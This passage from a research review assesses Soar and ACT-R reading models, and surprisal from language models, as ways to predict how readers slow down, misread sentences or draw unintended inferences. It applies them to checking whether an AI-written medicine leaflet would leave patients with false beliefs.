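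Parallel rules seem to help NL-Soar read at a plausible speed. One operator can include several grammatical steps, so NL-Soar can take 50 ms per operator without needing the shorter firing time that Brasoveanu and Dotlačil estimated for their ACT-R reader.

NL-Soar's memory for what it has read also comes from impasses. When a phrase refers to something new, Soar fails to recognise it and learns rules that will recognise it later. These rules do not allow direct recall. After reading "The dog is a Spaniel", NL-Soar cannot look up the dog's breed and has to generate possible breeds until one triggers the rule. A patient modelled this way, asked what not to take with the tablet, would have to think of the blue capsules before recognising them as the answer. ACT-R also depends on cues, but in ACT-R the warning becomes less available over time, and Lewis's account has no equivalent of that decay.

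### Soar agents that follow instructions

The 94 instructions came from Instructo-Soar, a 1993 system by Scott Huffman that used NL-Soar to learn procedures from a teacher. Its sentences were short commands and explanations about a few objects, such as "Pick up the yellow block". Its successor, Rosie, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instruction in restricted English that included words with a special meaning in a game, such as "captured". On mobile robots, Rosie has learned to make deliveries and patrol a building.

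Rosie interprets a sentence by connecting it to what the agent can perceive and already knows. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (Mohan, Mininger and Laird, 2016) shows that combining perception, task knowledge and recent experience helps when a phrase is too vague to identify an object. A patient faces the same problem with "it" in the warning. *Characterizing an Analogical Concept Memory* (2020) describes a related Soar agent, AILEEN, which treats comprehension as a search through its surroundings and its knowledge. When the search fails, the failure prompts interaction and learning. Someone reading a leaflet alone has no teacher to ask, so a reader model would need other rules for when understanding fails.

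Peter Lindes built Lucia, a comprehension system within Rosie that pays more attention to how people process sentences. It uses Embodied Construction Grammar, a notation that pairs patterns of wording with their meanings. *Ambiguity Resolution in a Cognitive Model of Language Comprehension* (Lindes and Laird, 2017) explains that Lucia reads word by word, keeps a single interpretation, and uses the sentence and the surroundings to resolve ambiguity. Like NL-Soar, it makes local repairs. An earlier paper by Lindes and Laird, *Toward Integrating Cognitive Linguistics and Cognitive Language Processing*, reports that their parser produced meanings a robot could act on and met ten cognitive criteria they had set themselves. These are reasonable tests for a robot's parser, but they don't establish that a person would take the same meaning from a sentence or make the same mistakes. The evidence for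 Rosie is also mainly the tasks it learned, and it doesn't include a comparison with how people understood the same instructions.

In his introduction, Laird rates Soar's ability to use language as "partial" and notes that even Rosie cannot process unrestricted language. He also gives Soar a "no" for common-sense knowledge, which makes up much of what a leaflet leaves unsaid.

Newer work uses language models to supply some of what Soar lacks. The Soar group published a paper in 2022 on prompting language models to help agents learn tasks, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses the models to write Soar rules. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) covers an agent that learns word meanings from a teacher, but it appears to be a repost of Rosie research from about 2012. A July 2026 review, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, still describes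 Soar in terms of operators, impasses and chunking.

### What Soar offers a reader model

Soar makes it easy to model a reader who gets stuck, thinks, and forms a new habit. It also has a richer memory of events than ACT-R. Its episodic memory automatically stores a snapshot of the top-level state after every decision, and retrieving one episode gives access to those before and after it. A simulated patient could replay the moment when it read the leaflet.

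Episodic memory may be too good for predicting mistakes, though, because old episodes become slower to retrieve but remain available unless the modeller decides otherwise. Semantic memory is more like ACT-R's, because it favours facts the agent has used recently and often. The choice between the two stores could therefore determine whether the patient remembers the warning the next day.

Working memory raises a similar problem. ACT-R has few buffers, so a simulated person must store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them later, and some may be lost. Soar's working memory has no size limit. Comparing the two architectures, Laird concludes that this makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to capture how people manage short-term memory. NL-Soar had to add its own limit of two phrases per role to explain why people have trouble with nested clauses,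 because Soar doesn't supply one.

Laird also says that nobody can automatically convert a model from one architecture to the other. Modelling the same patient in both would be a good way to check whether a prediction depends on the architecture, but a modeller would have to do much of the work twice.

Few Soar models have been tested against detailed human data. One of the best-fitting is Jule Schatz's model of the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for a word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "swiss", "cake" and "cottage". Its predictions explain 98 per cent of the variation in how hard people find the problems. Bryan Stearns's PROPS reproduces the learning curves of people practising mental arithmetic and text editing. Neither model reads a passage and predicts what someone will believe afterwards. Lewis later moved to ACT-R and, with Vasishth, built a theory of sentence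 comprehension in which fluctuating activation and interference between similar items limit what a reader can keep in mind (Lewis and Vasishth, 2005).

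## How well does an ACT-R model predict where readers slow down or misread a sentence?

NL-Soar holds at most two phrases for each grammatical role, so in that model a nested sentence is either readable or unreadable. In *An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval*, Lewis and Vasishth (2005) dropped that fixed limit and modeled reading as a series of ACT-R memory retrievals. In their model, a sentence is harder to read the more the earlier phrases it depends on have faded from memory or resemble other phrases.

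The model stores each phrase as a chunk with slots for its category, number, head word and links to neighbouring phrases. An ACT-R buffer holds only one chunk, so the simulated reader can't keep the whole sentence there at once. To link a verb with its subject, or "himself" with the person it refers to, the reader has to fetch the earlier phrase from memory by its features.

The reader attends to each word and retrieves its dictionary entry, as in Brasoveanu and Dotlačil's later model. A rule then sets retrieval cues from that entry and the phrase the reader expects next. Memory returns the most active chunk, and a second rule attaches the new word to that chunk and updates the expectation. The two rules together take 100 ms, plus a retrieval time that varies with the sentence.

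Lewis and Vasishth compared the model with five reading experiments. They set the latency factor *F* to 0.14 seconds for all five and left the other parameters at ACT-R's defaults. The model accounted for between 76 and 91 per cent of the variation in reading times. In a sixth simulation it graded doubly nested clauses from fairly easy to extremely difficult. These are good results for a model with one adjusted parameter, but each experiment compares only a few kinds of sentence, and the model's grammar covers few others. Lewis and Vasishth also concentrated on syntax and only partly met their goal of modelling meaning and reference too.

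### How a second noun slows readers down or speeds them up

Engelmann, Jäger and Vasishth (2019), in *The Effect of Prominence and Cue Association on Retrieval Processes*, explain the model's predictions with a sentence from an earlier experiment, "The surgeon who treated Jonathan had pricked himself". At "himself", the reader searches memory using two cues, grammatical position and gender. English grammar allows "himself" to refer only to the surgeon here. Jonathan is in the wrong position but has the right gender, so he competes with the surgeon. Psycholinguists call such a noun a distractor.

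The activation equations from the section on ACT-R predict how much Jonathan slows the reader. Suppose the reader met each noun once, one second ago, which makes the base level zero. Each cue has a weight of 0.5, the maximum association is 2, *F* is 0.2 seconds and there is no noise. If the patient in the sentence is Jennifer, only the surgeon matches either cue. The surgeon's activation is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and retrieval takes 0.2 × e⁻² seconds, or 27 ms. If the patient is Jonathan, the gender cue fits two nouns and contributes 0.5 × (2 − ln 2) = 0.65. The surgeon's activation drops to 1.65, and retrieval takes 38 ms. With equal weights, a second matching noun multiplies retrieval time by √2 whatever the value of *F*, but the slowdown in milliseconds is proportional to *F*, which modellers usually fit to the data.

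The prediction reverses if the sentence ends in "herself". Readers tend to assume that a surgeon is a man, so the surgeon now matches only the position cue. If the patient is Jennifer, she matches only the gender cue. Each cue matches a single noun, so neither cue loses strength, and both nouns have an activation of 1. Without noise, either would take 74 ms to retrieve. With noise, one noun has a higher activation than the other on any given occasion. Memory retrieves that noun, and its higher activation also makes retrieval faster. The reader is therefore faster on average with two equal candidates than with one, just as the average winning time in a race between two equal runners is better than either runner's average time.

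The table shows my calculation for all four versions, using the same settings and adding normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.3) to each noun's activation.

| Patient and ending | Cues the surgeon matches | Cues the patient matches | Average retrieval time | Chance of retrieving the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer … himself | Position, gender | None | 28 ms | Almost zero |
| Jonathan … himself | Position, gender | Gender | 40 ms | 0.9% |
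| Jonathan … herself | Position | None | 77 ms | 0.9% |
| Jennifer … herself | Position | Gender | 64 ms | 50% |

The last column makes the model relevant to checking a text, because a reader who retrieves the wrong noun misreads the sentence. For example, a reader who retrieves Jennifer thinks that Jennifer pricked herself.

The same could happen in a medicine leaflet with a sentence such as "The tablets that came with the capsules are safe with alcohol", which is an invented example. At "are", the reader looks for a plural subject, and "capsules" is also plural. With the settings in the table, 9 readers in 1,000 would conclude that the capsules are safe with alcohol. With a noise of 0.2 instead of 0.3, 2 readers in 10,000 would. If the specification tolerates one wrong belief in 1,000, the sentence fails with the noise at 0.3 and passes with it at 0.2.

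### Seventy-seven comparisons

Engelmann and colleagues tested the model against a 2017 meta-analysis of 77 comparisons from published reading studies. They first ran it with 10,980 combinations of parameter values, including all the values that ACT-R modellers commonly use. The model predicted only two effects. When a distractor matches a cue, readers slow down if the right noun matches every cue and speed up if it matches only some. This narrow range makes the theory testable, but the published results seem to include both slowdowns and speed-ups in each situation.

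| What the reader has to link | Right noun fits fully (model: slower) | Right noun fits partly (model: faster) |
|---|---|---|
| A verb and its subject, by singular or plural | No clear effect; some studies found a speed-up | Faster, as predicted |
| A verb and its subject, by other features | Slower, as predicted | No data in the meta-analysis |
| "Himself" or "each other" and the noun it refers to | No clear effect | Slower, contrary to the prediction |

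In two experiments that Cunnings and Sturt published in 2018, participants read sentences such as "Sue remembered the letter that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered". Readers spent about 20 ms less on "shattered" than when the butler had a tie instead of a cup, even though the sentence says that he shattered the letter, which is impossible. Under the ACT-R model, this happens because readers sometimes retrieve the cup from memory as the thing that was shattered.

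### A revised model

The mismatches could mean that the theory is wrong or the data are unreliable. Engelmann and colleagues pursued both possibilities. To address the first, they changed three of the theory's assumptions. In their revised model, nouns that are the subject or the topic get extra activation. A distractor weakens a cue more when it is more active, whereas in standard ACT-R only the number of matching nouns matters. A cue can also be associated with more than one feature.

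The first two changes explain why a distractor can speed readers up even when the right noun fits fully. In one experiment, participants read that James had worked at an army hospital, and then that "the soldier that he treated on the ward wounded himself". Some read "himself" faster than when the first sentence was about Helen. In the revised model, James is so active as the topic that the reader often retrieves him, and quickly. This implies that a leaflet mostly about the capsules, with one mention of the tablet, makes patients more likely to link "it" to the capsules.

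The third change concerns phrases such as "each other". "Each other" always refers to something plural and in the right position, so readers may learn to treat the two cues almost as one. In "The nurse who cared for the children had pricked each other", the nurse matches on position and the children match on number. In standard ACT-R, each cue supports one noun and the reader speeds up. If each cue also supports the other feature at half strength, both cues support both nouns, and the nurse gets a boost of 1.25. With "child" instead of "children", the boost would be 2. Using the earlier settings without noise, retrieval takes 57 ms with "children" and 27 ms with "child". This could explain why readers slowed down in studies of Hindi reciprocals and a Chinese reflexive.

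Revising the model reduced its average error from 18.1 to 14.5 ms for number agreement, from 7.0 to 5.0 ms for other links between verbs and subjects, and from 12.4 to 7.5 ms for reflexives and reciprocals. But Engelmann and colleagues estimated the new quantities from the same studies, so a better fit is expected. They say one cannot tell from the data which model is better.

The revised model still rules out a slowdown for partial matches together with a speed-up for full matches in the same experiment. The study with James and Helen reported this pattern among readers with low working memory capacity, so the revised model predicts that a repeat of the study will not find it.

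Engelmann and colleagues also ran both models without decay. The fit improved for agreement and reflexives but got worse for the other links between verbs and subjects. They caution that prominent distractors also tended to come earlier in the text in the published experiments, so the effects of prominence and decay may have cancelled out. Sentence-reading experiments give little support for decay, which was the main reason the simulated patient forgot the warning overnight. But these experiments cover only seconds, so they provide little evidence about decay over a day.

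### Small studies and different readers

Many of the 77 comparisons come from studies with a power of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent, so they would miss a real effect at least four times out of five. Those that do detect an effect tend to overestimate its size and may get its direction wrong.

A 2013 study with 40 participants found no evidence of the predicted speed-up for reflexives such as "herself", and the researchers argued that readers are immune to this kind of interference. A later reanalysis estimated a speed-up of 18 ms, with a 95 per cent interval from 72 ms faster to 36 ms slower. If the true speed-up were 23 ms, the ACT-R model's median prediction, a study the size of the 2013 one would detect it only 13 per cent of the time.

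The best evidence for the ACT-R prediction about reflexives comes from a study of 181 participants that Jäger and colleagues reported in 2019. They estimated a speed-up of 23 ms in total reading time, with an interval from 48 ms faster to 2 ms slower. This evidence is modest because the interval includes zero and the study had only a 42 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Yadav (2023), in *A computational evaluation of feature distortion and cue weighting in sentence comprehension*, takes a less favourable view and counts the missing speed-up for reflexives as a failure of the theory. Yadav fitted a model to individual readers in two studies and estimated that about a quarter gave grammatical position more weight than number, while the rest weighted the two cues equally. Such a mixture should produce a small average speed-up, so the two positions may be closer than they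 seem. Anyone using a reader model would then need to specify which kind of reader to simulate.

Yadav also compared models on 17 datasets about number agreement in four languages. The retrieval theory predicts that people read "was" more slowly in "The key to the cabinet was rusty" than in "The key to the cabinets was rusty". Estimates of this difference ranged from about 50 ms faster to 25 ms slower. The model that predicted the data best combined retrieval with memory distortion, in which the plural of "cabinets" sometimes spreads to "key". In this model, readers can also go wrong by retrieving the right noun with a wrong feature.

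### A parser that learns its grammar

A checker of AI writing must read arbitrary text, which Lewis and Vasishth's hand-written grammar can't do. Dotlačil (2021), in *Parsing as a Cue-Based Retrieval Model*, replaced that grammar with one learned from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with their structure. The parser stores each step in building those structures as a chunk that pairs a context with an action. The action takes in the next word, combines phrases, or marks a gap where a displaced phrase belongs. To read a new sentence, the parser retrieves the three stored steps that best fit the current context and takes the action with the most activation among them. It therefore retrieves grammar from memory the same way it retrieves words and subjects.

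The parser scored 71.3 per cent on new sentences on F1, which combines the share of its phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases it finds. Dotlačil acknowledges that this is far below the best parsers, but the parser correctly analysed the test sentences of a 2005 experiment, including the harder type, "The reporter who the photographer sent to the editor". After Dotlačil estimated four ACT-R parameters, the model's reading times were close to the participants' averages for twelve words, whereas Lewis and Vasishth had simulated only the difference at the verb. Without its grammatical component, the model's reading time for "sent" was too short in the harder sentences.

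The estimated time for one rule to fire was about 33 ms, between ACT-R's default of 50 ms and the 20 ms that Brasoveanu and Dotlačil estimated earlier. A simulation of an eye-tracking experiment reproduced much of the pattern of where readers looked back, but it needed a preparation time of 6 ms per eye movement, while the usual estimate is around 100 ms.

Dotlačil then moved from selected sentences to the Natural Stories corpus, in which 181 people read ten stories with a total of 10,245 words. The parser received the correct grammatical analysis at every word, so this tested whether activation predicts reading speed, not whether the parser can parse a story unaided. Higher activation went with faster reading, even after Dotlačil controlled for features such as word length and frequency, but the effect was tiny. A rise of one standard deviation in activation shortened reading time by about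 0.3 per cent, or roughly 1 ms on a typical word. This effect came from the number of cues that matched. The fan, which causes all the slowdowns from distractors in Lewis and Vasishth's model, had no detectable effect.

### Surprisal as a rival predictor

The main alternative to memory retrieval is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is in its context as the negative logarithm of its probability. Any language model can provide that probability, so surprisal doesn't need a hand-written theory of the reader. Dotlačil compared surprisal with activation on Natural Stories. Surprisal based on five-word sequences fitted reading times better than activation (log-likelihoods of −76,748 and −76,855, where higher is better). Activation fitted slightly better than surprisal from a grammar trained on the same treebank with the same labels (−76,867). It also remained a significant predictor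 when the analysis included several kinds of surprisal, so the two measures don't capture quite the same thing.

Surprisal has much wider support on ordinary text. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) summarises research in which surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages, and reading time rose in proportion to surprisal across more than 2.2 million English data points. But better language models do not always predict reading times better. The fit improves until a model has trained on about two billion words or word pieces, then worsens.

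Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, compared three families of language models at many stages of training. The models that best predicted reading times were those whose predictions most resembled simple statistics over two or three words. They suggest this is because readers' eyes usually leave a word within 250 ms, before the brain has fully integrated the words that came before it. They do not present this as a complete account of how context affects reading. But if they are right, the time people spend on each word of an ordinary text is weak evidence of what they understood.

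Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by giving language models limits like those of human memory. The results are mixed:

- Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, built several memory limits into small transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Limits that depend on the intervening words, as interference does, ranked first in five of six training settings, but no limit significantly improved on the plain model.
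- *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) gives its main result in the title.
- *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) reports that surprisal from a model of word sequences and surprisal from a model that also builds syntactic structure each improve on the other's predictions.

Surprisal's limits are clearer in difficult sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual test, which first estimates how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds to reading time in ordinary sentences. If surprisal explains all difficulty, the same rate should also predict the slowdown in garden-path sentences.

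Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, applied this kind of test to nested clauses. They had 475 people read sentences such as one about a violinist who leaves the stage. Readers spent 490 ms on "leaves" when it directly followed "The violinist", 539 ms after "The violinist that followed the conductor", and 583 ms after "The violinist that the conductor followed". The last two versions have the same four words between subject and verb, so distance alone can't explain the difference between them.

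Nusbaumer and colleagues found that, across all words, surprisal from every language model they tried correlated at just over 0.5 with reading times. At the main verb, the neural models ranked three four-word insertions in the same order of difficulty as readers did, with "in the large orchestra" easiest, then "that followed the conductor", then "that the conductor followed". But when the researchers converted surprisal into milliseconds for four of the models, none predicted more than 2 ms of the 93 ms slowdown in the hardest version. Three of the four wrongly predicted that readers would be faster after "that followed the conductor" than with nothing between subject and verb. Larger models did no better.

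Retrieval models explain this kind of slowdown, since the reader has to retrieve "violinist" after other nouns have intervened. However, Nusbaumer and colleagues did not run a retrieval model on their sentences, and one of their results seems hard for such a model to explain. Readers were faster after two nested clauses than after one (553 against 583 ms for the harder type), although more nouns should mean more competition and so a longer search.

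| Phenomenon | Retrieval models in ACT-R | Surprisal from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed across ordinary text | Small effect, about 1 ms in Dotlačil's test | Correlation of about 0.5, mostly from word frequency, word length and short sequences |
| Slowdown at a verb after a nested clause | Explained by the cost of retrieving the subject | Right order among insertions of equal length, but far too small |
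| Faster reading after two nested clauses than after one | Apparently the opposite prediction | Not predicted |
| Speed-up when a wrong noun partly fits | Explained by a race between two nouns | Not tested in the studies above |
| Which noun the reader chooses | Predicted as a probability | No prediction, since surprisal gives one number per word |

### From milliseconds to beliefs

The last row of the table matters most to someone checking a text, because the probability that a reader links "it" to the wrong medicine is a prediction about understanding, which surprisal doesn't provide. The evidence for these probabilities is indirect. Engelmann and colleagues evaluated the model on reading times alone, and a speed-up suggests a wrong retrieval only if the theory is right. Asking readers "Who pricked themselves?" would be a more direct test. Nusbaumer and colleagues did ask comprehension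 questions, but a programming error meant they kept only each participant's overall score, so nobody can use their data to check whether readers who slowed down at a verb understood that sentence.

A checker that flagged only the sentences where the simulated reader slows down could also miss some misreadings. Readers notice a garden path, but according to the retrieval model, those who settle on the wrong noun may read faster than usual and not notice the mistake.

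Most wrong beliefs about the medicine don't come from linking two words incorrectly. After "Do not take it with the blue capsules", Lewis and Vasishth's model has phrases in memory, each with its category, number and head word. Even if every link is correct, the model has no rules for concluding that taking the two medicines together is forbidden, or for connecting that conclusion with the capsules in the drawer. The experiments also end within seconds of the sentence, whereas the specification concerns what the patient believes a day later.

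## Can an ACT-R model predict what a reader will infer from a text?

A text can be true word by word and still leave the reader with a false belief. Suppose the assistant adds a sentence to its warning about the blue capsules:

> Do not take the two together at breakfast.

Suppose an assistant tells a patient not to take two medicines together at breakfast. The advice is correct, because the patient should never take them together. But a patient who expects every sentence to add something may wonder why the assistant mentioned breakfast, and conclude that the combination is safe at lunch. Lewis and Vasishth's model would not predict this inference, because it has no rules for working out why a writer said something.

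In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described how such conclusions arise. Speakers normally give listeners as much information as they need and no more, so a listener who gets too much or too little looks for a reason. Linguists call the conclusion they reach a pragmatic inference. Vera Demberg's group at Saarland University has modelled these inferences in ACT-R, first in a picture game and then in short stories. An older ACT-R model covers a different failure, in which readers overlook something false.

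### "She ate there!"

Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, showed that people often read something extra into a remark that tells them nothing new. Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, then asked readers to explain their conclusions. In one of their stories, Mary often goes to restaurants after work. David sees her leaving a Chinese restaurant and tells a friend, adding "She ate there!" The remark seems pointless because people who go to restaurants usually eat, but it makes sense if Mary usually doesn't, perhaps because she only has a drink. David never said that, and nothing else in the story suggests it.

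Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, tested their model on 1,056 responses from 193 people who each read six of 24 stories. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how often a character usually does something, such as how often Mary eats when she goes to a restaurant, and then gave a reason for the rating. Readers drew no inference in 43.3 per cent of the responses, concluded that the event was unusual for the character in 50 per cent, and considered but rejected that conclusion in 6.7 per cent.

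Liu and Demberg count the last two groups together as readers who drew the inference. This suits a study of reasoning, but a safety specification about belief would have to separate them, because a reader who rejects the idea doesn't end up with a false belief. Liu and Demberg acknowledge that the model has no step for rejecting an explanation that fits.

### How the simulated reader reaches an inference

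The model uses ACT-R's utility learning, which raises or lowers a rule's chance of firing according to how well it has worked. For the story about Mary, it runs like this:

1. The simulated reader takes "She ate there!" literally. The remark adds nothing, so this reading fails Grice's test.
2. The literal reading loses utility. The size of the penalty is one of the model's parameters.
3. If there is time left, the reader chooses whichever option now has the highest utility, after random noise. The options are the literal reading, explanations such as "she usually just has a drink", and a failed attempt to explain the remark.
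4. If the reader has already tried that option, it loses more utility and the reader chooses again.
5. If the reader chooses an explanation that makes sense of the remark, the search ends with the inference that Mary doesn't usually eat at restaurants. After a failed attempt, the reader goes back to step 3.
6. If time runs out first, the reader draws no inference.

The reader initially prefers the literal reading, so the penalty determines how long it takes to try anything else. In Liu and Demberg's first simulations, the literal reading starts with a utility of 5 and a successful explanation with −2.5. If each attempt takes a second and there is no noise, then with ACT-R's default learning rate of 0.2, the literal reading falls below −2.5 after three failures with a penalty of 10, and after six with a penalty of 5. With a penalty of 1, its utility never falls below −2, so the reader keeps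 retrying it until time runs out.

Liu and Demberg call the time limit "persistence". In their simulations, it affected the number of inferences more than the penalty did. The penalty mattered most for persistent readers, who have time for more rounds.

### Parameters from outside the task

Most of the ACT-R reading models described so far estimate at least one number from the reading times they try to explain. Liu and Demberg instead set the numbers that vary between readers and stories from other measurements:

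| Number | Source | Range in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence of each reader | Score on Raven's Matrices, a reasoning test with geometric patterns | 25 to 45 |
| Starting utility of the literal reading, for each story | Other people's ratings of how typical the event is, given only the context | 1 to 5 |
| Starting utility of each explanation, for each story | Surprisal of the explanation in GPT-J-6B, a language model | −5 to 1 |

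An ACT-R model that Stocco and colleagues published in 2021 links persistence to performance on Raven's Matrices. In the model, people solve a matrix by trying out possible rules, and they do better if they persist longer and drop failed rules faster. Ryzhova and colleagues found that people with higher Raven's scores drew more inferences from redundant remarks, and persistence could explain why.

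Liu and Demberg had GPT-5.2 write five explanations for each story and added those that participants had given. They then generated 20 paraphrases of each explanation and used the one with the lowest surprisal under GPT-J-6B. Leaving out the participants' explanations made almost no difference to the results, which is useful for checking a text that nobody has read yet.

Some of the choices depend on the model's behaviour. Liu and Demberg chose the range for persistence after pilot simulations, and Raven's scores give no reason to assign 25 to the lowest scorer and 45 to the highest.

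The typicality ratings may also shift the model's predictions in the wrong direction. Liu and Demberg note that people tend to draw more inferences when the event is more typical. But their description implies that a more typical event gives the literal reading a higher utility, and in their simulations a stronger preference for the literal reading makes inferences rarer.

### Fifty-seven per cent

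The full model correctly predicted whether the reader drew an inference in 57.3 per cent of 1,056 responses. A version with the same parameters for every reader and every story was correct in 51.8 per cent. However, readers drew an inference in 56.7 per cent of the responses, so a program that always predicts one would be correct only about six fewer times than the full model.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well the model predicts readers' inferences. The table below separates the responses in which people drew an inference from those in which they didn't. The last column averages accuracy on the two groups, so blind guessing scores 50 whichever answer it favours. That column and the bottom row are calculated from Liu and Demberg's figures.

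| Version | Accuracy | Correct when people drew the inference (sensitivity) | Correct when they did not (specificity) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same parameters throughout | 51.8% | 61.8% | 38.8% | 50.3% |
| Persistence varies by reader | 56.4% | 59.2% | 52.7% | 56.0% |
| Utilities vary by story | 55.3% | 85.8% | 15.4% | 50.6% |
| Both vary | 57.3% | 67.8% | 43.6% | 55.7% |
| Always predict an inference | 56.7% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

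Persistence carries some information, since the versions that include it score about 56 in the last column. That is a modest but real result for a model whose only information is how well someone did on a test with geometric patterns. The information about the stories adds almost nothing. The version that uses only that information predicts an inference for about 86 per cent of the responses that contained one and about 85 per cent of those that didn't.

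This doesn't suit checking a text, because a deployer usually has the text but no reasoning scores for its readers, and wants to know whether one wording will mislead more people than another. The share of readers who accepted the inference ranged from 15 per cent for one story to 71 per cent for another. Liu and Demberg point out that most stories lie close to 50 per cent, which makes them hard to tell apart. They also suggest that stories with few plausible explanations produce fewer inferences, and several of the stories with the lowest rates fit this.

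The model is more useful as an explanation. It implies that people who reason well are more likely to reach the unsupported conclusion about Mary, because they search for longer after the literal reading fails. If that holds for medicine leaflets, patients who reason well are the most likely to decide that the combination is safe at lunch. A deployer who tested the text only on a simulated reader that stops searching early would miss this misreading.

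The main alternative, the rational speech act framework, explains inferences without simulating mental steps. It models a listener who uses probability theory to work out what a sensible speaker would have meant by the words. *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning* (2022) uses this framework to explain why readers infer more from a redundant remark that has an exclamation mark or begins with "Oh yeah". Liu and Demberg's model doesn't represent such emphasis. But the rational speech act model treats all readers as equally rational, so it can't explain why only some of them draw the inference.

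Liu and Demberg also cite a 2024 study in which large language models failed to draw these inferences as people do. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

### A test on new people

The loop comes from a model of a simpler task. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2025), in *An ACT-R model of resource-rational performance in a pragmatic reference game*, simulated people who see three coloured shapes and receive a one-word message about one of them. The sender can only say "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle". If the message is "red" and the display includes a red triangle and a red square, the square is the better guess, because the sender could have called the triangle "triangle" but had no other word for the square.

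Other rounds are harder. Suppose the display shows a red triangle, a red circle and a green circle, and the message is "red". The sender could have used another word for either red shape, but "triangle" would have fitted only one shape, while "circle" would have fitted two. "Red" therefore probably refers to the red circle.

The simulated player can take the message literally (about 1 second), count the sender's other options (about 3.5 seconds), or check whether those options would have been clear (about 4 seconds). As in the story model, the player starts with the literal strategy, penalises any strategy that fails, and guesses when time runs out. The 2025 paper reports only simulations, which reproduced the gap between easy and hard rounds and people's improvement with practice, although the simulated players did somewhat better than real ones.

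Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026) tested the model's predictions in a preregistered experiment with 149 new participants, reported in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*. To measure persistence, they gave participants 20 anagrams, five of which had no solution, and compared how long people spent on the impossible ones before skipping them with how long they took to solve easy ones. A separate learning task measured how strongly people respond to failure, which corresponds to the model's penalty.

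More persistent people chose the intended shape more often, as the model predicts. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because the prediction came first and the researchers measured persistence in a task unrelated to communication. The evidence about the penalty is weaker, because its effect was in the predicted direction but the 95 per cent interval included zero. The measure may be part of the reason, since more than 40 per cent of participants never reached the learning targets in the task used to measure the penalty. Duff and colleagues had planned to exclude these participants but kept them in the analysis.

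The numerical predictions did less well. Even after Duff and colleagues fitted the model to the new data, it overestimated how accurate people were, how fast they improved, and how much persistence and the penalty mattered. It also predicted that more persistent people would take longer to respond, but they didn't. Even so, it generalised better to held-out data than simpler versions of itself and two rational speech act models did.

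The parameters did not carry over from one experiment to the other, which may be the most worrying result for anyone who wants to predict new readers. Duff and colleagues estimated the average penalty at 1.0 in data from an earlier experiment and at 9.1 in their own. They had changed the task to encourage effort, for example by telling players after each round whether they were right, and they suspect that both the penalty and persistence depend on a person's motivation in a particular task. If so, a patient could persist much more or much less with a leaflet than with anagrams.

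Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, found that people who are better at working out what others think, not only those who are better at logical reasoning, draw more of these inferences. Duff and colleagues represented this in their 2025 simulations by giving some players a higher starting utility for the more demanding strategies, but they had no way to derive that utility from a test score.

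### Readers who miss what a text says

Many people fail to notice errors in sentences. When researchers asked "When an aircraft crashes, where should the survivors be buried?", about 80 per cent did not object that nobody buries survivors. About 40 per cent accepted a statement that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, even though they knew the story was about Noah and the researchers had warned them that sentences might contain errors.

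Budiu and Anderson, in *Interpretation-Based Processing*, explain this with an ACT-R model that reads a sentence by searching its memory for a matching fact. After the first phrase, the model retrieves the fact that best matches the words so far. It compares each new phrase with the concept that has the same role in that fact. If the two are similar enough, the model keeps the fact. Otherwise, it searches for another. If the search fails, the model stores a record of the failure, which Budiu and Anderson call a bug, and reads on. At the end, it links the sentence to the fact it has settled on.

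When the question is how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, the words about animals lead the model to retrieve the fact that Noah took two. "Moses" is similar enough to "Noah" that the model detects no mismatch and answers "two". The same tolerance lets it interpret metaphors, such as "drops of molten silver" for stars.

The similarity scores come from latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that rates words as similar if they occur in similar texts. The average similarity between the wrong word and the correct one was 0.44 for errors that experimenters had designed to be hard to spot, and 0.33 for more obvious errors, such as putting Adam on the ark.

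| Question | People who missed the error | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wrong name (Moses) | 46% | 55% |
| Less similar wrong name (Adam) | 29% | 24% |

Budiu and Anderson's model gets the order right and comes fairly close to the rates at which people miss errors, but small changes in similarity have large effects on its predictions. It misses 40 per cent of the errors at a similarity of 0.38 and 68 per cent at 0.48. Across individual questions, measured similarity correlated only modestly (0.33) with how often people missed the error. The model is therefore much stronger evidence for the general rule that readers miss errors resembling the truth than for a prediction about a single sentence.

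This rule matters for AI-written text because a language model's mistakes are often plausible. The danger is greatest when an instruction changes. Suppose the patient has taken the tablet every morning for a year and a new leaflet moves it to the evening. "Morning" and "evening" occur in similar texts, so the simulated reader would probably match the new sentence to the old fact and keep taking the tablet in the morning, even though the leaflet is correct.

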